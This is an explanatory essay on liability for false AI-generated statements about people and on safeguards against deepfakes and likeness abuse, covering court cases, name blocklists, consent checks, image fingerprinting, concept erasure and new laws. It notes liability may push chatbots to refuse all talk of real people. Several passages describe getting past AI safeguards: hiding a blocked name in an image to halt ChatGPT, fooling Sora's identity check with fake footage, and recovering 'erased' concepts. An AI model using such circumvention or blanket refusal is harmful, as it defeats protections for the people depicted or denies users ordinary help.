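It can be hard to prove that anyone else read a false answer. Claimants can see the answers to their own questions, but the answers other people received are in the company's records. Starbuck says two people approached him about false claims they had received from Google's AI. He has not named them, and his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that this could become a problem later. Wolf River is in a stronger position because its former customers explained why they had left.

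### How a company can be at fault before anyone complains

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it could invent facts. Cason rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. She also accepted expert evidence, which Walters did not rebut, that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce such errors.

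This reasoning is persuasive if a company knows only that errors are possible, but less so if errors are practically certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 10 million answers about people every day and that one in 100,000 falsely accuses someone of a crime. The developer can be confident that about 100 such accusations will appear tomorrow, but it cannot know in advance who will be accused.

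Henderson and colleagues note that courts have not yet decided whether this general knowledge is enough for negligence. They doubt it is enough for actual malice, because courts have usually required knowledge of a particular falsehood, or deliberate avoidance of the truth about it. A claimant suing a company must also show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. That requirement is much easier to apply to a newspaper, where an editor approves each article, than to a chatbot, where nobody reads the answers before users do.

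A claimant might do better by identifying a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Walters offered no expert evidence or documents to show one. Another claimant could argue, for instance, that a search tool should output an accusation of wrongdoing against a person or firm only if a source supports it and is clearly about that person or firm. A reliable check like this would have caught the errors about Battle and Wolf River, though it would cost money and block some true accusations.

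Henderson and colleagues propose that courts stop looking for a state of mind behind AI-generated statements and hold a developer liable only if it did not follow standard practices for reducing falsehoods. This would give developers a reason to improve their systems without making them pay for every error. But someone who lost a job over a false AI-generated claim of theft would receive nothing from a developer that had followed those practices.

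### What changes after a complaint

Once someone complains, the company may know that a particular statement is false. Starbuck sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both before the first of the 22 statements. Neither side gave the letters to Judge Adams, so she did not know which accusations they identified. She let the case continue because the letters could have listed the same accusations and reached people able to prevent them. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers and not to the engineers responsible for its AI, but Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no part in policing the AI's answers.

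Quinn Emanuel notes that fault traditionally depends on what a publisher knew when it published. This protects a newspaper that receives a complaint after an article has gone to print. It protects a chatbot's developer less, because each new answer is a new publication. However, a new answer may contain a new falsehood, and a company that receives a letter about an invented riot does not learn from it that its chatbot will later invent a shooting.

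Keene's evidence of notice may be stronger than Starbuck's. He alleges that he complained to Google in May and June 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. If he proves this, the apology would show that someone at Google knew about specific false statements. He would still have to show that the later statements repeated those errors and that Google could have prevented them.

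Correcting a model can be difficult. Meta told Starbuck's lawyer in August 2024 that it had dealt with the false claims about the Capitol riot. According to his complaint, Meta's chatbot repeated them in December and by April 2025 was also describing him as a Holocaust denier. An earlier complaint by noyb concerned a public figure's date of birth. OpenAI reportedly said it could not correct the date and could suppress it only by blocking everything about the person.

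Henderson and colleagues suggest that companies could have a duty to act when someone reports a persistent error. They acknowledge that this fits chatbots imperfectly, because there is often no stored page to take down. People could also make false reports to hide the truth. A man who went to prison could send the same report as a man the chatbot had confused with him, so the company would have to investigate before acting.

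The law may discourage companies from correcting errors. If a developer trains its model to stop making a particular false claim, a claimant could use this as proof that the developer knew about the problem. Henderson and colleagues argue that a good-faith attempt to remove falsehoods should not increase a company's liability.

A German court can forbid someone from repeating a false statement without first finding them at fault. In 2013, Germany's highest civil court held that Google had to act on autocomplete suggestions once it knew of a violation. The suggestions had linked a businessman to fraud and Scientology. A Munich court treated an AI summary as Google's own statement, which suggests that Google could be responsible even before a complaint. In that case, the publishers had complained first, and according to ASIS International, Google had not corrected the summary.

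### The incentive to praise everyone or say nothing

A developer could also reduce its legal risk without making its model more accurate. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warned in 2023 that liability could encourage systems that "only say positive things about people" or avoid discussing people at all. A model that refused to discuss any named person or firm would not have invented a lawsuit against Wolf River, but it could not have told customers about the attorney general's real lawsuits against other solar companies.

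Defamation law penalises only false statements that damage a reputation, so it encourages flattery. Suppose a school asks a chatbot about a job applicant who has abused pupils, and the chatbot falsely describes the applicant as an admired teacher. This could be far more dangerous than falsely accusing the applicant of theft, but the applicant has no reason to sue, and the pupils have no defamation claim because the statement is not about them.

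Areas of law other than defamation sometimes cover harm from false praise. In Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), a student sued the former employers of a school administrator who had sexually assaulted her. They had given him misleadingly positive references, allegedly despite knowing about earlier complaints against him, and the California Supreme Court held that they could be liable. A chatbot's developer could argue that it knew nothing about the man its model had praised, just as it could if the model had falsely accused him.

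## Safeguards and laws that take account of who is depicted or named

A company could avoid most of these harms by refusing every request about a real person. It would only need to know whether the person is real. The rule works best for photographs, because an uploaded photograph usually shows a real person. It would protect the classmate in the bikini picture without anyone having to identify her, but it would also stop her from removing a stranger from her own holiday photograph. For text, the rule would be absurdly restrictive, because a chatbot following it could not say who the prime minister is.

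OpenAI has gradually relaxed this approach for images. When it introduced its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it blocked uploads of realistic faces for several months. In March 2025 it began to let ChatGPT draw adult public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company did not want to decide who was important enough to protect. An opt-out list avoids that decision but protects only people who know about it.

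### Lists of blocked names

In November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name "David Mayer" ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) explains that a filter outside the language model stopped any answer containing a listed name. Users found five other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. ChatGPT had falsely accused both men of wrongdoing, so OpenAI probably listed names in response to complaints. But Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI, was not on the list, and Turley said the company had never contacted him.

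OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed the block. Even if OpenAI intended the other blocks, they too applied to everyone with a listed name, not only the person who needed protection. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also blocked true statements about the mayor of that name, including that he had exposed the bribery.

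Such a list does not protect a person whom an answer describes without naming. This list also did not apply to the version of the models that OpenAI offers to developers, so an app built on them could still have repeated the false claims. Strangers could also use the list to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have hidden a listed name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

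A more precise list would record the false claim and enough about the person to distinguish them from others with the same name. The filter could then block "Brian Hood, the mayor, went to prison for bribery" and allow everything else. The company would have to keep a short file on each person, and someone would have to check that the claim was false.

### A filter for one kind of edit

In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes a filter that blocks requests to undress or sexualise someone in an existing photograph but allows requests for new pictures of fictional characters. Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, built it in about an hour with tools from his own company, Zentropi. A language model applies a written policy to each request, so an operator can correct a mistake by editing the policy instead of retraining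 the model. According to Willner, the filter handles euphemisms, one-word commands and several languages.

The filter checks whether a request concerns a photograph of a real person, but not whether that person consented, so it would refuse a sex worker who wanted to edit her own advertisement. That may be acceptable, given how much worse a missed abuse is than a wrong refusal in the earlier example.

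Willner reports that the filter performs well on real requests from X, but he gives no error rates. He had not tested it on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse on one. The users in his examples hardly disguised what they wanted, but they would have a reason to if a platform blocked plain requests. Willner concludes that platforms which fail to prevent this abuse have chosen not to prevent it. This is convincing for requests such as "undress her", but less so for "put her in something for the beach", where a company first has to decide whether to forbid the picture.

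### Likeness by permission

OpenAI tried a different approach in Sora, a video app launched in September 2025. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip in the app, turning their head and reading numbers aloud. OpenAI used the clip to check that a live person was present and to build the likeness. The user then chose who else could use the likeness: nobody, selected people, mutual followers or everyone. They could also see every video that included them, withdraw permission and delete videos.

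This gave the system more information about the person than a filter normally has, but people still appeared without permission. OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures, and users made degrading ones of Martin Luther King Jr. until the company stopped them in October 2025 at his estate's request. The actor Bryan Cranston's likeness also appeared although he had not opted in, and OpenAI promised stronger protection. Reality Defender, a firm that sells deepfake detection, said it had fooled the identity check within a day with fake footage of well-known people. The firm had a commercial interest in the result, but the method is plausible because fake footage could fool a check that relies on video.

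Permission to use a face also covers scenes the person never approved, so a friend with access could make someone appear to confess to stealing from a till. OpenAI soon let users add written restrictions, such as a ban on political commentary. The system also blocked too much, because satirists could not depict a politician who had never opted in. OpenAI renamed the feature after a trademark dispute and announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, so the design had well under a year of public use.

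Companies that clone voices can run a similar check by asking the speaker to read out an unpredictable sentence and comparing the recording with the sample to be cloned. Having users tick a box to promise they have permission does not show whether the speaker consented. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical way to establish the speaker's consent.

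### Matching pictures and faces that are already online

StopNCII, a free service that a British charity launched in 2021, helps adults keep intimate pictures of themselves off participating platforms. Software on the person's device turns a picture they select into a *fingerprint*, a short code that records the picture's broad pattern of light and dark, and sends only the code. One common method, Meta's PDQ, produces 256 ones and zeros. Resizing a picture changes few of them, so a platform can treat two pictures as the same if their codes differ in about 31 places or fewer. The codes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places.

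The fingerprint identifies a picture that somebody objects to, without revealing who that person is. But the victim needs a copy of the picture to make the fingerprint, and a new fake made from the same photograph has a different fingerprint. Sites that do not take part will not block the picture. Because the picture never leaves the device, the service cannot check that it is intimate or that it shows the person who submitted it. Someone could submit a news photograph, so platforms have to review what they match.

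Face matching can find new fakes. In October 2025 YouTube began offering it to people who earn money from their channels. They submit an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube searches uploads for that face. The person reviews the matches and can ask for removal. YouTube decides each request and says it considers parody. The matches can include genuine clips of the person, so a match does not establish that a video is fake or unwanted. The service would not help the neighbour in the theft story, because she has no channel.

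### What it costs to recognise a face

A company can recognise famous people from photographs that are already public. To protect the neighbour in the same way, it has to obtain an image of her face, store a description of it and compare that with other people's uploads. She can't replace her face if the company loses this data. The company or the police may also want to use it later for something else. In December 2025, CNBC reported concerns that the terms for YouTube's service might let Google train AI on the face data it collects. YouTube said it had never used the data that way and would review the wording.

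People who never signed up also lose some privacy, because the system has to analyse every face in an upload to find the enrolled ones. A stalker could also use face matching to track a woman who is hiding from him. If he managed to enrol her face, the service would alert him whenever someone posted a new picture of her. Requiring an identity document to enrol makes this harder, but the company then holds users' identity documents as well as their face data.

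False matches also increase as more people enroll. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. If 100,000 people have enrolled and users upload a million faces a day, the system makes 100 billion comparisons and about 100,000 false matches daily. With ten times as many people enrolled, it would make about a million false matches a day.

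Before changing a photograph of someone, an image editor could check that the user is the person shown. It could ask the user for a live picture, compare the two faces on the user's phone and then delete both. This requires one comparison and no database, and it would protect people who had never heard of the service. It would wrongly refuse a user whose friend had agreed to the edit, unless the friend could approve that picture from her own phone. It would not protect someone whose partner forces her to approve.

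The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has asked for similar restraint in age checks. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to avoid age checks that unambiguously identify users, and not to store a user's age permanently on the basis of the EU's child-protection rules alone. By the same reasoning, an editor could record that a check succeeded and discard the face.

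In 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye trained a neural network to reconstruct rough thumbnails from the codes produced by PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprinting tool. Because such codes may reveal something about the original picture, a service that stores them for intimate pictures still has to protect them, although a leaked code is much less harmful than a leaked picture.

### Removing a person from a trained model

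Developers can also try to make a model forget a face. An image generator starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts what noise to remove. Its prediction with a name in the prompt differs from its prediction without one, and the difference steers the picture towards the person's face. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), reverse this effect. They train the model so that its new prediction for an unwanted word is

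new = without − η × (with − without),

where "with" and "without" are the original model's predictions with and without that word, and η sets the strength. The word then steers the picture away from what it used to produce. They demonstrated the method mainly on nudity, artists' styles and objects, but a developer can use a person's name instead.

Minh Pham and colleagues, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), found that concept erasure methods often stop a word from producing the matching picture without deleting what the model has learned. They recovered supposedly erased content by searching for a new input code that produced it, without changing the model's weights. Erasure can also distort pictures of other people with similar names, and it does not affect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

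Private people gain little from this method, because most generators have probably never learned their faces and a user can upload a photograph instead.

### Marks that show where a picture came from

EU law requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read. The last grace period, for systems on the market before August, ended on 2 December 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The mark can help an editor recognise a fake picture of a railway bridge, but it does not show whether a real person in a picture agreed to appear.

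Guan and colleagues propose a mark that also identifies the account that made the picture. They hide a signed code in the pixels because users can remove labels stored alongside a picture, and platforms may lose those labels when they re-encode it. Of the five hiding methods they tested, the one that spread the code through a coarse version of the picture withstood blurring best.

In this design, investigators decode the mark only after a classifier has flagged the picture and its caption as harmful. This limits tracing, which matters to a satirist whose government wants to identify them. But a classifier cannot recognise a polite false accusation, so a complaint from the person depicted would often be a better reason to decode the mark. The system also works only if the generator adds the mark, and someone who runs an open model at home can leave it out.

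### What triggers a law

Between 2019 and 2021, Patrick Carey put the faces of more than a dozen female former classmates onto pornographic videos and posted them with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers. New York had no law against such fakes of adults. Mohlin (2025) recounts in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms* that prosecutors could charge him under laws against child abuse images only because they found one video of a victim who had been under age. Many American states have since passed laws against such fakes, and Mohlin compares what triggers them.

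| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Delaware's law mentions a particular type of neural network | Courts may exclude ordinary photo editing and new methods |
| The source pictures | Virginia requires the use of the victim's own image | A fake made from other pictures may escape |
| Realism | In California, a reasonable person must believe the picture is authentic | A label or an implausible scene may defeat the case |
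| The result | Florida asks whether an identifiable person appears with nude body parts that are not theirs | The law still has to define "identifiable" |

Mohlin prefers the last approach because the victim suffers the same harm whichever program the maker used. A law that depends on the technology used can also cover too much. In 1984 *The Nation* printed a cartoon of Henry Kissinger naked on top of a woman whose head was a globe. Mohlin argues that the same drawing would be illegal under Indiana's broad definition if the artist had made it on a computer. Requiring some realism would exclude the cartoon, but Mohlin objects to requiring that viewers believe the picture is real, since humiliation doesn't depend on belief.

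The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate pictures of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. Mohlin thinks that someone who makes such a picture could probably escape prosecution by labelling it as fake, because Congress copied the definition from an earlier bill but left out a sentence that ruled out this defence. This is only an inference, and courts could reasonably hold that a label does not make the picture itself less realistic. Florida's law, by contrast, states that a disclaimer is no defence.

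In England and Wales, the offence of sharing an intimate image covers pictures that show or appear to show a person, including fakes. The prosecution must prove that the person did not consent and that the sharer did not reasonably believe they had. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal intimate images and remove those they learn about.

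### The European ban on "nudification" tools

The EU has gone further by regulating the tools as well as the people who share the pictures. Its ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

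A provider breaks the rule if such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A general image generator can therefore comply by refusing all requests for such material. A tool intended for intimate pictures of real people must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent, in line with data protection law.

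The narrow definition protects some legitimate uses by leaving out cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, clothes-fitting apps that expose nothing intimate, and certain medical uses. It also leaves out the picture of the classmate in the bikini, because the ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the pictures that Grok produced would therefore fall outside the ban, though data protection or criminal law may still cover them.

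Another exclusion, which is harder to defend, covers edits to an existing intimate picture that do not increase the exposure or change the sexual activity, such as replacing the background or adding a heading. A heading could give the name and address of the woman pictured, and a new background could show her workplace, either of which could harm her more than added nudity would.

These rules put the most pressure on companies. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a boy who makes a fake of a classmate would usually be dealt with under criminal law. Jarovsky also notes that for small firms the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A "nudify" site with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. Its owner might treat that as a business cost, but regulators can also order a product off the market.

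National authorities such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur will do much of the enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). The Commission has powers over AI built into the largest platforms. Open models are harder to police because people can run and alter them at home. AlgorithmWatch warned that making their developers liable for every misuse would discourage research and favour large companies. Köver explains that someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the altered version, but regulators would first have to find that person.

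The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. A Minnesota law bans technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" missing from the picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law restricts free speech. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, condemns such apps but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad.

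A federal judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court then blocked it temporarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither decision settles whether the law violates freedom of speech. The EU's drafters anticipated this kind of objection and justify their restriction on expression by pointing out that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows depictions with consent.

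### Removal after a complaint

A filter cannot tell whether the person in a picture agreed to it, but that person can say in a complaint that they did not. Under the Take It Down Act, American platforms must remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove copies. The duty began in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC wrote to a dozen websites that month, according to Newsroom America. Victims can now report a platform that misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

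In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues report that Britain also has a 48-hour rule, but the EU has no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites that host deepfake pornography or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" such material, including about one in six of the female members. Only eight, all women, had manipulated pictures that were still online. For 22 members, a page with their name linked to tools for making fakes. A search by name misses pictures that nobody has labelled, so the count of eight is probably too low.

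The audit shows that a complaint system relies on the victim to discover the picture and find someone to report it to, often on a small site abroad. Even after a site goes offline, search engines may still list its pages, as they did for 26 members. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines drop every result from a site once the authorities have seized it, which would help people who never learned they were on it.

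Fast removal also makes false complaints more effective. A jealous former partner could report a sex worker's own advertisements as non-consensual, and the platform would have two days to decide. The platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps the pictures up, but, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, the law shields it from liability if it wrongly removes them. The Act has no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object, and no specific penalty for a knowingly false request. Before the bill passed, President Trump told Congress that he would use it for himself too, which critics took as a sign of how powerful people might use it.

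The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse and had long sought a criminal law, also warned that people would misuse the removal rule. The rule is too new for good data on false claims, but copyright offers a comparison. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google. About 4% targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, and nearly 30% were of doubtful validity. Companies had sent most of the requests automatically, so the rate of false claims about intimate pictures could be quite different.

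An objection procedure like the one in copyright law would need care, because it could reveal the victim's details to the abuser or put the picture back online during the dispute. A platform could instead hide the picture at once, hear from both sides in private and restore it if the complaint proves false. A sex worker who was falsely reported would then lose a few days' income but keep her account.

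### Digital replicas, satire and news

Laws on digital replicas cover ordinary speech and performances as well as sexual images. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's name, likeness and voice, and can apply to companies whose tools exist mainly to make unauthorised copies. California requires an estate's consent for certain replicas of dead performers. In 2024 and again in 2025, US senators proposed the NO FAKES Act, which would create a nationwide right over voice and likeness. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed letting people demand the removal of realistic imitations of themselves.

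These laws and proposals make exceptions for uses such as news, criticism, satire and parody. The Take It Down Act's criminal offence also excludes fakes of adults that concern a matter of public interest and permits good-faith disclosure to the police, but its removal rule has no exception for public interest. A newspaper that published a blurred but recognisable fake to report on an attack against a politician might commit no crime but still have its article removed from a social network.

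Exceptions for satire are difficult to build into a filter because a comedian and a fraudster may both ask for a minister's voice reading the same absurd announcement. The comedian broadcasts it in a sketch show, where nobody mistakes it for the minister, and the fraudster sends it to a radio station as news. A voice service that requires the minister's consent stops both, but if it exempts anybody who mentions comedy, the fraudster can mention it too. The service could give the comedian a recording with an audible label that is hard to remove, which might spoil the joke slightly but would make the recording much less useful for fraud.
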